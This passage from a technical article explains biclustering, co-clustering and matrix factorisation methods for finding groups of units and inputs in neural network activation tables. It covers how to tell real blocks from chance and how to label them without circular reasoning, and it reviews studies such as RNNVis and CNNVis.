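where $\pi$ and $\omega$ are the proportions of units and inputs in each group, and $f$ is the probability or density of an entry, given the parameters $\theta$ for that pair of groups.

Since the groups are unknown, most algorithms estimate the probability that each unit or input belongs to each group. They estimate the parameters from the current probabilities, update the unit probabilities with the input probabilities held fixed, do the reverse, and repeat. Like the spectral checkerboard method, this approach allows different numbers of unit and input groups. We can also compare fits with different numbers of groups, because each fit assigns a likelihood to the table.

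These probabilities measure uncertainty about which group a unit belongs to, not its degree of membership. A unit with a probability of 0.5 for the cat group and 0.5 for the car group belongs to only one of them, and the two are equally likely. With thousands of inputs, there is usually enough evidence to bring the probabilities close to 0 or 1. A unit that responds to both cats and cars therefore needs a third group.

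Silent units can also make the fit fail. If every entry in a block is zero, its estimated variance is zero. The normal density at the mean is $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$, which grows without limit as $\sigma$ approaches zero, so the algorithm can raise the objective without limit by isolating a group of silent units. Setting a minimum variance prevents this. A two-part distribution fits sparse data better. One part models the probability that a unit fires, and the other models the spread of its activation when it does.

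Dhillon, Mallela and Modha (2003), in *Information-Theoretic Co-clustering*, use a different objective, based on how much the units tell us about the inputs. Unlike Dhillon's 2001 method, it doesn't pair each group of rows with one group of columns. Here is their example, multiplied by 100, with units as rows and inputs as columns:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 5 & 5 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 5 & 5 & 5 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 5 & 5 & 5 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 5 & 5 & 5 \\ 4 & 4 & 0 & 4 & 4 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 & 4 & 0 & 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

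The entries add up to 100. Dividing by this total turns the table into a probability distribution, as if we drew one unit of activation at random and noted its row $X$ and column $Y$. The *mutual information* $I(X;Y)$ is how much knowing the row tells us about the column, in bits. For this table it is about 0.696. If we record only the groups $\hat X$ and $\hat Y$, some of that information disappears, and the method looks for the groups that minimise the loss

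$$I(X;Y) - I(\hat X; \hat Y)$$

The best choice with three row groups and two column groups puts adjacent rows in pairs and splits the columns down the middle. The grouped table is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.3 \\ 0.2 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its mutual information is 0.600 bits, for a loss of 0.096. The last two units, which respond to both kinds of input, get a group of their own.

For each row group, the algorithm builds a prototype that predicts how a member's activation spreads over the inputs. It then moves each row to the group with the closest prototype, does the same for the columns, and repeats. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_y p(y) \log (p(y)/q(y))$, where $p$ is the row's distribution and $q$ is the prototype. The loss never increases between steps, but the algorithm can get stuck at a local minimum.

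A prototype splits a row group's activation between the column groups, then divides each part among that group's columns in the proportions seen across the whole table. The last two rows, for example, have a plain average of (0.20, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10, 0.20, 0.20), but their prototype is (0.18, 0.18, 0.14, 0.14, 0.18, 0.18). Each group of units therefore needs only one number per group of inputs, so with 10,000 inputs in 80 groups it needs 80 numbers instead of 10,000. On sparse tables of words and documents, Dhillon and colleagues found that clustering the words as well gave better document clusters, which they attribute to having fewer numbers to estimate. The same might hold for a sparse activation matrix.

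The divergence is a problem for sparse tables because it is infinite when a row has any activation where the prototype has none. Suppose the first unit starts in the third group by accident and also fires very faintly on the fourth input. If the second unit is alone in the first group, that group's prototype is zero on the last three inputs. The first unit can then never join the group, even though the two rows are almost identical. Adding a small constant to every prototype avoids this. The analyst also has to remove any negative entries and silent units, which have no distribution.

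Banerjee, Dhillon and colleagues (2007) developed a general algorithm that includes this method and a squared-error version as special cases. Squared error makes sense for signed tables, whose negative entries can't be probabilities.

### Non-negative matrix factorisation

In all of these methods, a unit is either in a block or not, even if some of them also record strength. *Non-negative matrix factorisation*, or NMF, gives every unit and every input a weight in every component. It approximates the table as

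$$A \approx WH, \qquad W \geq 0, \quad H \geq 0$$

$W$ has one row per unit and one column per component, and $H$ has one row per component and one column per input. The usual objective is to minimise the sum of squared differences between $A$ and $WH$. The table of cats and cars factorises exactly with two components:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 8 & 4 & 6 & 0 & 0 \\ 4 & 2 & 5 & 3 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 4 & 6 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 & 3 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 2 & 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

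The first component is about cats and the second is about vehicles. The first has a weight of 2 for the whisker unit and 1 for the shared unit, and weights of 4, 2 and 3 for the photographs with cats. The shared unit has a weight of 1 in both components, so its response to the cat on a car is 1 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 5. To turn a component into a block, we choose one cut-off for the unit weights and another for the input weights.

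Lazzeroni and Owen note that many methods fit this form and differ only in their constraints. Singular vectors can have positive and negative weights but must be orthogonal to each other. In k-means, every row has a 1 for one component and 0 for the rest. The constant-layer version of plaid also uses only 0s and 1s, but a row can have several 1s.

A common algorithm starts from random positive weights and alternates between

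$$H_{cj} \leftarrow H_{cj} \frac{(W^T A)_{cj}}{(W^T W H)_{cj}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad W_{ic} \leftarrow W_{ic} \frac{(A H^T)_{ic}}{(W H H^T)_{ic}}$$

If the current product is too large in the entries a weight affects, the fraction is below 1 and the weight shrinks. The weights never become negative, and a weight that reaches zero stays there. The result depends on the starting values, so it helps to compare several runs. Researchers have applied factorisation to the activations of language models and to image networks, for which Saini and Papalexakis used a coupled form.

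Because the weights can't be negative, components can only add. This makes them easier to interpret as parts, but they can't describe inhibition. If the shared unit responded to cats and to cars but did not respond to a cat on a car, the two components above would still predict a response of 5.

Empty blocks aren't a problem for NMF, since a component of zeros explains nothing. But when activations are sparse, small groups explain very little. In the layer of 200 units, each firing at 1 on 500 inputs, the sum of squares is 100,000. The block of eight units by ten inputs accounts for 80 of that, whereas a component for any single unit would account for 500. With a limited number of components, NMF is unlikely to use one on the block.

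### When the factors are ambiguous

We can multiply the first column of $W$ by 10 and divide the first row of $H$ by 10 without changing the product, so the size of a weight is arbitrary until we fix a scale. One option is to scale each component so that its largest input weight is 1. The unit weights then become 8, 4 and 0 for cats, and 0, 3 and 6 for vehicles. These are the units' responses to the photograph with the highest weight in each component, which is the cat for cats and the car for vehicles.

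A more serious ambiguity can remain after this. Consider two units and two photographs:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the first factorisation, each unit responds to one feature and each photograph contains both. In the second, each photograph contains one feature and each unit responds to both. Both factorisations fit the table perfectly, so we can't tell from it whether the units have mixed responses or the photographs have mixed content. An analyst would need other inputs, such as photographs that contain only one of the features.

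The table of cats and cars doesn't have this problem. The whisker unit responds only to the first component and the headlight unit only to the second, and each component is the only one present in some photographs. The resulting zeros rule out every other exact solution with two components, apart from rescaling and reordering the components. Sparse tables are more likely to have such units and inputs, so their solutions are more likely to be unique in this sense.

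*Semi-non-negative factorisation* handles tables with negative entries by keeping $H \geq 0$ and letting $W$ take either sign. Each component is then a pattern of units going up or down, and each input contains a non-negative amount of it. The algorithm alternates between ordinary least squares for $W$, which gives $W = AH^T(HH^T)^{-1}$, and non-negative least squares for $H$. If every input had a weight of 1 on one component and 0 on the others, this would be k-means on the inputs, with the columns of $W$ as the centres. The method keeps each unit's positive and negative values in one row instead of splitting them into two.

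The cost is that the solution is never unique when there are two or more components. On the table of cats and cars, for example, this is also exact:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 & 5 & 3 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 2 & 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first component now covers every photograph, and the second describes how the response to vehicles differs from the first. The shared unit has a weight of 0 in the second component, so it no longer appears to be a vehicle unit. To choose one solution, the analyst has to add a preference, such as sparse weights, and the blocks will depend on that preference.

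### Choosing a method

The table lists each method by the pattern it looks for, with its main risk on sparse activations.

| Pattern sought | Method | Main risk on sparse activations |
|---|---|---|
| Each group of units active on its own group of inputs | Spectral co-clustering | A unit and an input that are active only with each other take up a singular vector |
| A typical level for every pair of groups | Spectral biclustering | Zeros have no logarithm and can prevent rescaling |
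| The same, with a likelihood for comparing fits | Latent block model | Blocks of zeros have no variance |
| The same, for non-negative tables treated as probabilities | Information-theoretic co-clustering | Infinite divergences block good moves |
| Units that rise and fall in parallel on some inputs | Cheng and Church's method | Empty blocks come first |
| Units that respond strongly together on some inputs | LAS | Single units outrank real groups unless the analyst transforms the entries |
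| Overlapping blocks that add up, with stronger and weaker members | Plaid model | Large faint blocks and a few extreme values take over |
| Graded weights for units and inputs, with no negative entries | NMF | Small groups explain too little to get a component |
| Graded weights, with negative entries | Semi-non-negative factorisation | The same, and different components can fit equally well |

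## Telling real blocks from chance

All of these algorithms return blocks even from pure noise. Spectral co-clustering sorts any table into as many groups as the analyst asks for, and a search for strong blocks always returns the strongest one it finds. A high block average or a plot with clear blocks is therefore weak evidence until we know what the same algorithm returns on a table with no blocks.

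### How strong a chance block can be

Suppose the entries in a table of 1,000 units by 1,000 inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. If we pick ten units and ten inputs before seeing the table, the average of their 100 entries has a standard deviation of 0.1, so an average of 0.3 is three standard deviations above zero.

An algorithm picks them after seeing the table, and it has a lot to choose from. The number of 10 by 10 blocks is

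$$\binom{1000}{10}^2 \approx e^{108}$$

The expected number of blocks averaging at least $\tau$ is this number times $1 - \Phi(10\tau)$, the chance that any one block averages that high. *On the maximal size of Large-Average and ANOVA-fit Submatrices* finds the strength of chance blocks from the $\tau$ at which this expected number falls to one, which here is about 1.44. So the best block in pure noise should average about 1.4 standard deviations, which would be 14 standard errors for a block fixed in advance.

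By the same reasoning, the largest square block with an average of at least 1 that we would expect by chance is about 18 by 18 in this table and about 26 by 26 in a 10,000 by 10,000 table. The size of chance blocks grows only with the logarithm of the table's size, so a very large block with a high average is unlikely to arise by chance.

A search may not find the best block, though. Gamarnik and Li (2016), in *Finding a Large Submatrix of a Gaussian Random Matrix*, proved that for blocks of a fixed size in ever larger noise tables, one run of the search that LAS uses ends with an average about $\sqrt2$ times lower than the best possible. As a rough guide, that average would be 1.0 here, or ten standard errors. They also describe an algorithm that adds rows and columns one at a time and, for larger blocks, reaches an average about a third higher than that search does. Restarts also help.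 With 10,000 random starts on noise tables of 200 by 200 and 500 by 500, the search found blocks close to the predicted sizes. The level reached by chance therefore depends on the algorithm and on how long it runs, so the fairest benchmark is to run the same search, with the same settings, on tables without blocks.

### Null models

Normally distributed noise is a poor choice for those tables, because sparse activations differ from it whether or not they contain blocks. A better null model keeps the basic properties of the real table and removes only the block structure.

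The simplest shuffle permutes each unit's row separately, so each unit keeps the same responses, including its zeros and extremes, but on random inputs. If the real table has a stronger block than the shuffled ones, the units respond together more than independent units with the same response distributions would.

A block can be statistically significant for an uninteresting reason. Suppose four units each fire on two of six photographs, and all four fire on the same two because those two have very high contrast. After row shuffling, the four units would match again in only one of 3,375 tables on average, so the block looks highly significant even though it only shows that some photographs excite every unit.

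*Swap randomisation* deals with this for yes/no tables. Pick two units and two inputs at random. If the four cells where they cross look like the left-hand pattern, replace them with the right-hand one, or the reverse:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \leftrightarrow \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Entries that can't be swapped stay as they are. After many attempted swaps, the ones have moved, but each unit still fires on the same number of inputs and each input still excites the same number of units. In the example, two columns are full and four are empty, so no swap is possible. Every randomised table therefore contains the block, and the block no longer appears significant.

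| What we randomise | What stays the same | What a block shows if it beats the null |
|---|---|---|
| Every entry, drawn afresh from a normal distribution | The size of the table | The table is not normal noise |
| Each unit's responses, shuffled over all inputs | Each unit's firing distribution | The units respond together more than independent units would |
| Each unit's responses, shuffled within each class of input | Each unit's firing distribution on each class | The units have something in common beyond the class labels |
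| The positions of the ones, by swaps | Row and column totals | The block doesn't follow from active units and exciting inputs alone |

A p-value comes from running the whole search on each null table and recording its best score. If $b$ of $N$ null tables score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is $(1 + b)/(1 + N)$, so with 99 null tables it can't go below 0.01. Because each null table contributes its best block, the comparison accounts for the search over the $e^{108}$ candidates. The second and third blocks from the real table can be compared with the same null scores, which is a conservative test.

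### How many blocks to ask for

A table with $K$ clear groups tends to have about $K$ large singular values, followed by a drop, so many analysts choose $K$ by looking for the drop. But there may be more than one. In a table of emails among 154 Enron employees, Rohe and colleagues found two drops, one consistent with two groups and the other with five. They were looking for people who send messages to one part of the company and receive them from another, and the result depended on the number of groups they chose. The person who stood out most was a director of regulatory affairs with two groups and an energy trader with five.

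Small blocks may produce no drop, for the same reason that spectral co-clustering missed the group of eight units. The largest singular value of our 1,000 by 1,000 noise table is about 63, and adding 1.2 to every cell of a 20 by 20 block contributes a singular value of only 24. Yet the block is much too strong to be chance, because the best 20 by 20 block in pure noise averages about 0.97. *On the maximal size of Large-Average and ANOVA-fit Submatrices* shows that, in large tables, blocks generally produce no drop if their sides grow more slowly than the square root of the table's side (about 32 here).

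We can also hide some entries, fit the blocks to the rest, and predict each hidden entry by the average of its block. Suppose we hide the wheel unit's response of 9 to the van in the first toy table. If we treat the whole table as one block, the prediction is 4.1. If we put the wheel and window units in a block with the vehicles, the prediction is 7.8. Adding groups reduces the error on hidden entries as long as the groups follow real structure, and tends to increase it once they follow noise. It is better to hide scattered entries than whole columns, since an input with no visible entries can't be assigned to a group. Near-duplicate inputs make the method unreliable, because very small groups can predict a hidden entry well from the matching entry of a near-duplicate that is still in the table.

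Latent block models allow formal criteria. A common one is the *integrated completed likelihood*, or ICL. For a yes/no table of $m$ units by $n$ inputs, with $K$ groups of units and $H$ groups of inputs, its large-table version is

$$\begin{aligned} \mathrm{ICL} = {} & \sum_k |I_k| \log \frac{|I_k|}{m} + \sum_h |J_h| \log \frac{|J_h|}{n} \\ & + \sum_{k,h} |I_k||J_h| \left[ B_{kh} \log B_{kh} + (1 - B_{kh}) \log (1 - B_{kh}) \right] \\ & - \frac{K-1}{2} \log m - \frac{H-1}{2} \log n - \frac{KH}{2} \log(mn) \end{aligned}$$

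where $B_{kh}$ is the share of ones in a block. The second line is highest when each block is nearly all ones or nearly all zeros. The last line charges for complexity, and in a 1,000 by 1,000 table its final term costs 6.9 per block. We fit many combinations of $K$ and $H$ and keep the one with the highest total.

Watanabe and Suzuki (2019), in *Goodness-of-fit Test for Latent Block Models*, object that neither held-out entries nor ICL gives a probability of error. ICL also plugs in a single estimate of the groups, with no guarantee that the result is a good approximation. Their alternative is a test of whether a given number of groups is enough:

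1. Fit $K_0$ groups of units and $H_0$ groups of inputs.
2. Subtract from each entry the mean of its block, and divide by the block's standard deviation.
3. Square the largest singular value of the result and call it $\hat\lambda$.
4. Compute

$$T = \frac{\hat\lambda - a}{b}, \qquad a = (\sqrt m + \sqrt n)^2, \qquad b = (\sqrt m + \sqrt n)\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt m} + \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)^{1/3}$$

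If the blocks capture all the structure in the table, step 2 leaves only noise, and in large tables $T$ follows the Tracy–Widom distribution. We reject the grouping at the 1% level if $T$ is at least 2.02. For a 1,000 by 1,000 table, $a$ is 4,000 and $b$ is about 25, so the cut-off for $\hat\lambda$ is about 4,051. If the grouping has too few groups, $T$ grows with the size of the table, in proportion to its side length to the power 5/3. We first test one group of each kind, then (1, 2) and (2, 1), then all pairs that add up to four, and so on, and stop at the first pair that the test does not reject.

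On simulated yes/no tables with four row groups and three column groups, ICL found the right numbers of groups more often than the test when the blocks differed clearly, but the test did better in some cases where they differed little. When ICL was wrong, it usually chose too few groups. On a real table of 435 members of the US Congress by 16 votes from 1984, the test chose 9 groups of members and 14 groups of votes, while ICL chose 3 and 13. I would not read much into the 14, since the theory applies to tables with many rows and many columns, and 14 groups leave most of the 16 votes in groups of their own.

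The test has two more problems with activation tables. First, it makes the same independence assumption as the stochastic co-blockmodel. Real layers violate that assumption, so some correlation will remain after step 2, and the test will probably keep indicating that more groups are needed. Second, it assumes that no block is too small relative to the table. It would probably miss the 20 by 20 block above, so acceptance doesn't rule out further blocks.

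The number of groups can also be high because the pattern isn't a grid. The table with separate overlapping blocks in the first section has two blocks, but a grid needs four groups of units and three groups of inputs to describe it, which makes twelve blocks. Watanabe and Suzuki (2021), in *A Goodness-of-fit Test on the Number of Biclusters*, count blocks directly, testing zero, one, two and so on. A unit may belong to several blocks, but each cell may belong to at most one. The test's guarantee requires an algorithm that finds the right blocks in large tables, but they know of none for this kind of structure, and their experiments use a heuristic.

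### Stability and agreement scores

If a block is real, it should come back when we repeat the analysis with something unimportant changed. To measure this we need a score for how well two groupings agree. The *adjusted Rand index* counts pairs of units. Let $t_1$ be the number of pairs that the first run puts together, $t_2$ the number that the second run puts together, $s$ the number that both put together, and $N$ the number of all pairs. Then

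$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{s - t_1 t_2 / N}{\tfrac12 (t_1 + t_2) - t_1 t_2 / N}$$

The term $t_1 t_2 / N$ is the overlap we expect if we keep the group sizes but assign units at random. Identical groupings score 1, and random ones score about 0.

Suppose one run groups six units as {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and another as {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. Of the 15 pairs of units, the first run puts 6 together, the second puts 7 together, and 4 are together in both. Random groupings of the same sizes would share 2.8 on average ($6 \times 7 / 15$), so the score is $(4 - 2.8)/(6.5 - 2.8)$, or 0.32, where 6.5 is the average of 6 and 7. The two runs treat 10 of the 15 pairs the same way, but random groupings of these sizes would agree on 7.6 on average.

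The index works for units or for inputs, but only when each unit or input belongs to exactly one group. For two overlapping blocks, a simple substitute is the number of cells they share divided by the number in at least one of them.

What a high score means depends on what changed between the runs:

- **Random starts.** Agreement means that the algorithm reliably reaches the same answer on this table. It says nothing about other photographs.
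- **Resampled inputs.** Draw half of the photographs at random, rebuild the table, including its scaling, and run the algorithm again. The units are the same each time, so we can also record how often each pair ends up together. A share near 0 or 1 is firm, while a share near one half suggests a unit like the curve unit, which has no good home.
- **Retrained networks.** This is the hardest test, and it tells us whether the blocks depend on an accident of training. Unit 17 in one network has no special relation to unit 17 in another, and as Li and colleagues found, many units have no close counterpart at all. The photographs are the same, however, so it is easiest to compare the groups of inputs.

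A clustering can be stable even when there are no groups. If the points form one long, even cloud, k-means with two groups will cut it across the middle nearly every time. We should therefore compute the same stability scores on null tables and check whether the real table is more stable.

### Blocks that describe the input set

Resampling and shuffling both treat inputs as separate pieces of evidence, so they give badly wrong results when some inputs are copies. If the columns of the earlier 1,000 by 1,000 noise table were only 100 photographs, with ten identical copies of each, the ten units that happened to respond most to any one photograph would average about 2.7 on all ten copies. That one photograph would therefore produce a 10 by 10 block with an average of 2.7, in a table where independent noise would reach 1.44.

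Video frames, overlapping patches and lightly edited copies of a text cause much the same problem. Row shuffling won't reveal it, because shuffling scatters the copies and makes the null tables too weak a comparison. We can keep one column per source, or move all copies from the same source together whenever we shuffle, resample or split the data.

The mix of classes matters too. For example, a wheel unit might fire on every taxi and bus, a yellow unit only on taxis, and neither on dogs.

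| Taxis | Buses | Dogs | Correlation of the two units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.50 |
| 5% | 5% | 90% | 0.69 |
| 9% | 1% | 90% | 0.94 |

The last collection has almost no buses to separate the two units, so they will appear to belong to a taxi block, even though the network is the same in all three rows. A common class also dominates the total error. If dogs are common, a method that minimises this error may divide them by breed and put all the vehicles in one group. Repeating the analysis with equal numbers of inputs per class is an easy check. If a block disappears, it reflected the make-up of the collection at least as much as the network.

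### Labelling a block without circular reasoning

After an algorithm returns a block, researchers usually look at its inputs, think of a label, and count how many of those inputs fit it. This is circular because the label came from those same inputs.

A label can fit a random block well by luck. Suppose there are 200 possible labels ("outdoors", "something round", "mostly red"), each true of a random 10% of the photographs, and a block contains ten photographs chosen at random. A given label fits one of them on average and has about a 1.3% chance of fitting four or more. But the chance that at least one of the 200 labels fits four or more is 92%. So most random blocks have a label that looks significant at the 5% level, and a person can think of far more than 200 labels.

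Comparing the units' activations inside and outside the block has the same flaw. The algorithm chose the block's inputs because the units respond to them, so even in pure noise the difference is about 1.4 standard deviations.

A split into discovery and test inputs repairs both:

1. Before any clustering, divide the inputs at random, keeping copies and frames from one source on the same side.
2. Use only the discovery inputs to scale the table, choose the number of blocks, run the algorithm and think of labels.
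3. Write each label as a rule that another person could apply, such as "contains a taxi".
4. Have someone apply the rule to the test inputs without seeing any activations.
5. Compare the units' responses to test inputs that fit the rule with their responses to the rest.

For the noise block, the difference in step 5 would now be close to zero. For a real taxi block it should remain, though it will usually shrink. It is worth reporting both how many of the taxis excite the units and how many of the strongest responses are to taxis, since a block can do well on only one of these measures. With 30 blocks to test at the 5% level, one or two labels should pass by chance, so the threshold needs to be stricter. A label that passes describes what the units respond to, but testing whether the network uses those units requires ablation, which needs its own controls.

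A statistical correction can sometimes replace the split. *Selective Inference for Latent Block Models* (Watanabe and Suzuki, 2020) addresses the related problem of testing whether a fitted grouping is correct on the same table that produced it. The algorithm picks the grouping with the least variation inside its blocks, so an ordinary test tends to accept that grouping even when it is wrong. The paper derives the distribution of the test statistic given that the algorithm chose this grouping, which allows the whole table to be used for both fitting and testing. But the calculation assumes independent normal entries, and the exact version is too slow for large tables, though the paper offers an approximate one. The method also needs a precise rule for how the grouping was selected, and nobody can write down such a rule for a person who labels a block "taxis" after looking at ten photographs.

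If a label fails on the test inputs and the analyst revises it after looking at the failures, the revised label needs to be tested on new inputs, because the old ones have now been used for discovery.

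## What studies of image and recurrent networks found

The first well-known use of biclustering on a neural network was in CNNVis, the visualisation tool from *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. CNNVis groups the neurons in each layer and draws lines for the connections between groups in neighbouring layers. It uses biclustering to find where several groups all connect to the same groups in the next layer, so that it can draw fewer lines. For example, if three groups all connect to the same four groups, seven lines that meet at one point can replace the original twelve. The rows and columns are both neurons, so a block shows which neurons feed which others. Later studies used inputs as either the rows or the columns.

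### Words and hidden units

Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, presented RNNVis, a tool for networks that read a text one word at a time and update their hidden state after each word. The entries in its table are *expected responses*. The expected response of unit $i$ to word $w$ is the average change in the unit when that word arrives:

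$$\hat s_i(w) = \frac{1}{n_w} \sum_{t:\, w_t = w} \left( h_i^{(t)} - h_i^{(t-1)} \right)$$

where $n_w$ is the number of times the word occurs and $h_i^{(t)}$ is the unit's value after word $t$. Suppose "love" moves a unit from 0.1 to 0.7 in one review, and from −0.5 to −0.1 in another. The changes are 0.6 and 0.4, so the expected response is 0.5.

Changes are useful because the hidden state starts at zero, so the changes at every word add up to its final value. If the unit has a weight of 2 on the score for "positive review" and 0 on the score for "negative review", a change of 0.6 adds 1.2 to the first score and multiplies the odds of "positive" by $e^{1.2}$, about 3.3.

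The measure also counts a unit's forgetting as a response to the next word. If a unit jumps to 0.8 at "not" and drifts back to 0.5 at the following word, that word gets a response of −0.3, regardless of its meaning.

Ming and colleagues ran Dhillon's spectral co-clustering on the table of units and words. Their first network was a language model, trained to predict the next word of a text, with two layers of 200 LSTM units. LSTMs are recurrent units with gates that control what they keep and forget. For these, RNNVis tracks the cell state, an internal memory, instead of the hidden state. They asked for ten clusters in the last layer. One word cluster contained the prepositions "with", "for", "by" and "as", and another contained "would", "could", "should" and "will". A third mixed adjectives, determiners and pronouns, though many of these, such as "her" and "its", also come before nouns.

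Nobody had trained the network to recognise parts of speech. Ming and colleagues argue that it responds similarly to related words because of how it updates its hidden state, and not only because the words have similar embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network). But every update takes the word's embedding as an input, so two words with nearly identical embeddings will get nearly identical responses whatever the units do. Clustering the embeddings alone would have shown how much the units add to the grouping.

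The prepositions had strong links to two of the ten unit clusters. The cluster labels alone would not have shown this, because spectral co-clustering pairs each word group with one unit group. RNNVis shows it by also drawing a line between each word cluster and each unit cluster, with a width that depends on the average response between them. In this case study, it left out lines weaker than 20% of the strongest. Averaging every block of the reordered table, including those off the diagonal, reveals such links in any co-clustering.

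An expert then compared an LSTM with a plain recurrent network of the same size, 600 units per layer. The plain network responded much more strongly to most words. The expert suggested that the LSTM's "lazy" updates help it remember things for longer, which fits its better predictions. However, the two networks' response strengths aren't on the same scale, because the plain network's hidden state must stay between −1 and 1, while an LSTM's cell state has no such limit.

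In a model trained on Shakespeare, "hath", "dost" and "art" shared a cluster with "have", "do" and "are", but "thou" and "you" had different response patterns. A literature expert explained that "thou" was singular and informal in Shakespeare's time, while "you" was plural and formal. This is a small point in the method's favour, since the researchers had not expected the difference.

### Missing words and an unbalanced training set

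The best-known result from RNNVis is its second case study, which examined a network with a single layer of 50 gated recurrent units (GRUs), which are simpler relatives of LSTMs. The network learned to classify Yelp restaurant reviews as positive or negative, with 89.5% accuracy on the validation set and 88.6% on the test set.

The expert asked for two clusters, expecting one for each sentiment. As he expected, one contained negative words like "never" and "not", and the other contained positive words like "love", "awesome" and "helpful". But "bad" and "worst" were missing from the visualization, even though they were in the reviews, so the expert suspected that the network treated positive and negative reviews unequally. The team checked the data and found about three positive reviews for every negative one. They balanced the data by oversampling and retrained the network, and its accuracy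 rose to 91.52% on the validation set and 91.91% on the test set. "Rude", "worst" and "bad" then appeared in the negative cluster.

The picture led to a useful correction, but counting the labels would also have revealed the imbalance. The improvement is also hard to interpret. Ming and colleagues don't say whether they rebalanced the test set. If they did, the two test accuracies aren't directly comparable, because always answering "positive" would score 75% on the old mix and 50% on the new one. Oversampling usually means repeating examples from the smaller class. If they did this before splitting the data, copies of the same review could be in both the training and test sets.

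Four outside experts later explored both networks with RNNVis and had to guess which one performed better. All four were right, but random guessing would produce that result one time in sixteen. The experts in the two case studies were co-authors of the paper.

In a further experiment, the expert entered "I love the food, though the staff is not helpful" and the same sentence with its halves reversed. At "though", the cluster of units for negative words changed much more in the first sentence, where praise came before the word. The clustering table doesn't show this difference because its single column for "though" averages over both cases.

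### How the signs enter the algorithm

Expected responses can be negative, but Dhillon's algorithm needs non-negative entries. The RNNVis paper uses the signed responses as edge weights and never explains how they enter the algorithm. The results rule out some possibilities. In the rebalanced network, "worst" and "excellent" had nearly opposite response patterns, as in this invented example:

| Unit | "Worst" | "Excellent" |
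|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Second | −0.4 | 0.4 |

Absolute values are unlikely, because they would make the two columns identical and put the words in the same cluster, when the words were in different ones. The signed table doesn't work either, because the "excellent" column adds up to −0.2 and the algorithm takes the square root of that total. Adding 0.6 to every entry gives columns of (1.2, 0.2) and (0, 1.0), which are easy to separate. Clipping at zero would also separate them.

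The choice of conversion affects the clusters, because a single very negative response can leave the values in a shifted table almost equal. Someone reproducing the RNNVis clusters would have to try several conversions to see which one matches.

Ming and colleagues didn't switch off any units, so they didn't test whether the network relies on each cluster of units to process the words paired with it. The section of their paper headed "An ablation of an LSTM" instead walks through the tool's features.

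### Clustering contributions

Lu and Ester ran an ablation. They hypothesized that a layer contains separate groups of neurons for different tasks. For example, 20 of a layer's 100 neurons might predict class A and another 20 might predict class B. To look for such groups, they scored how much each neuron contributed to the network's prediction on each input, using conductance, DeepLIFT or guided backpropagation (a gradient method that passes only positive signals backwards). They then biclustered the table of scores into disjoint groups of neurons, which they called functional modules.

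The modules were reportedly very sparse, with only a few neurons mattering for predicting any small set of inputs. The inputs in each block shared clear features even though the algorithm used no labels. Ablation showed that the modules played "a critical role" in telling inputs apart. But the networks, the data and the size of the modules are not given in either the abstract or Lu's summary of the project. These sources support the claim that removing modules had an effect, but not how large it was or whether the damage was limited to inputs in the same block.

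The shared features may also owe something to the way attribution tables work. Suppose the taxi score is twice the first unit's activation, and the beagle score is twice the second's. A taxi activates the units at 5 and 4, and a beagle activates them at 4 and 5. The network gets both right. If each column holds contributions to the predicted label, we get

$$\text{activations: } \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{contributions: } \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}$$

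The activation table is almost flat, while the contribution table is block-diagonal. Its blocks correctly show which unit determined each answer. But inputs with the same predicted label look alike in this table partly because their columns refer to the same output. If both columns used the taxi score, the contribution table would have (10, 8) in its first row and zeros in its second, and the blocks would disappear.

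Melander, Alaoui and colleagues also work with contributions in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition (CODEC)*, but decompose them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each input's list of contributions from a few reusable patterns. As in non-negative factorisation, units and inputs can belong to several patterns at once. Melander and colleagues present the patterns as causal. Contributions are closer to causes than activations are, but they are still estimates of what would happen if a unit changed.

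*Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, 2025) groups neurons in vision models by repeatedly checking whether they depend on each other and have related meanings. Each group, or circuit, represents one concept relevant to a given query. The activation matrix can't show these dependencies. But because the method starts from a query, it doesn't give an overview of a whole collection of inputs, as co-clustering is meant to.

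### Pixels, units and images in one factorisation

Saini and Papalexakis (2020), in *Analyzing Representations inside Convolutional Neural Networks*, added pixels to the table. For each colour channel $c$ they built a matrix $D_c$ of pixels by images, and for each layer $l$ a matrix $A_l$ of units by images. They then factorised all of these together:

$$D_c \approx P_c F, \qquad A_l \approx O_l F, \qquad P_c,\, O_l,\, F \geq 0$$

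$P_c$ contains the pixel weights, $O_l$ the unit weights and $F$ the image weights. $F$ is the same in every equation, so each component links one set of images to a pattern of pixels and a group of units in each layer. *Multi-aspect Matrix Factorization based Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Saini and Papalexakis, 2022) calls this combination of images, pixels and units a "concept". The fitting uses the multiplicative updates of ordinary NMF, except that the update for $F$ sums terms from all the matrices.

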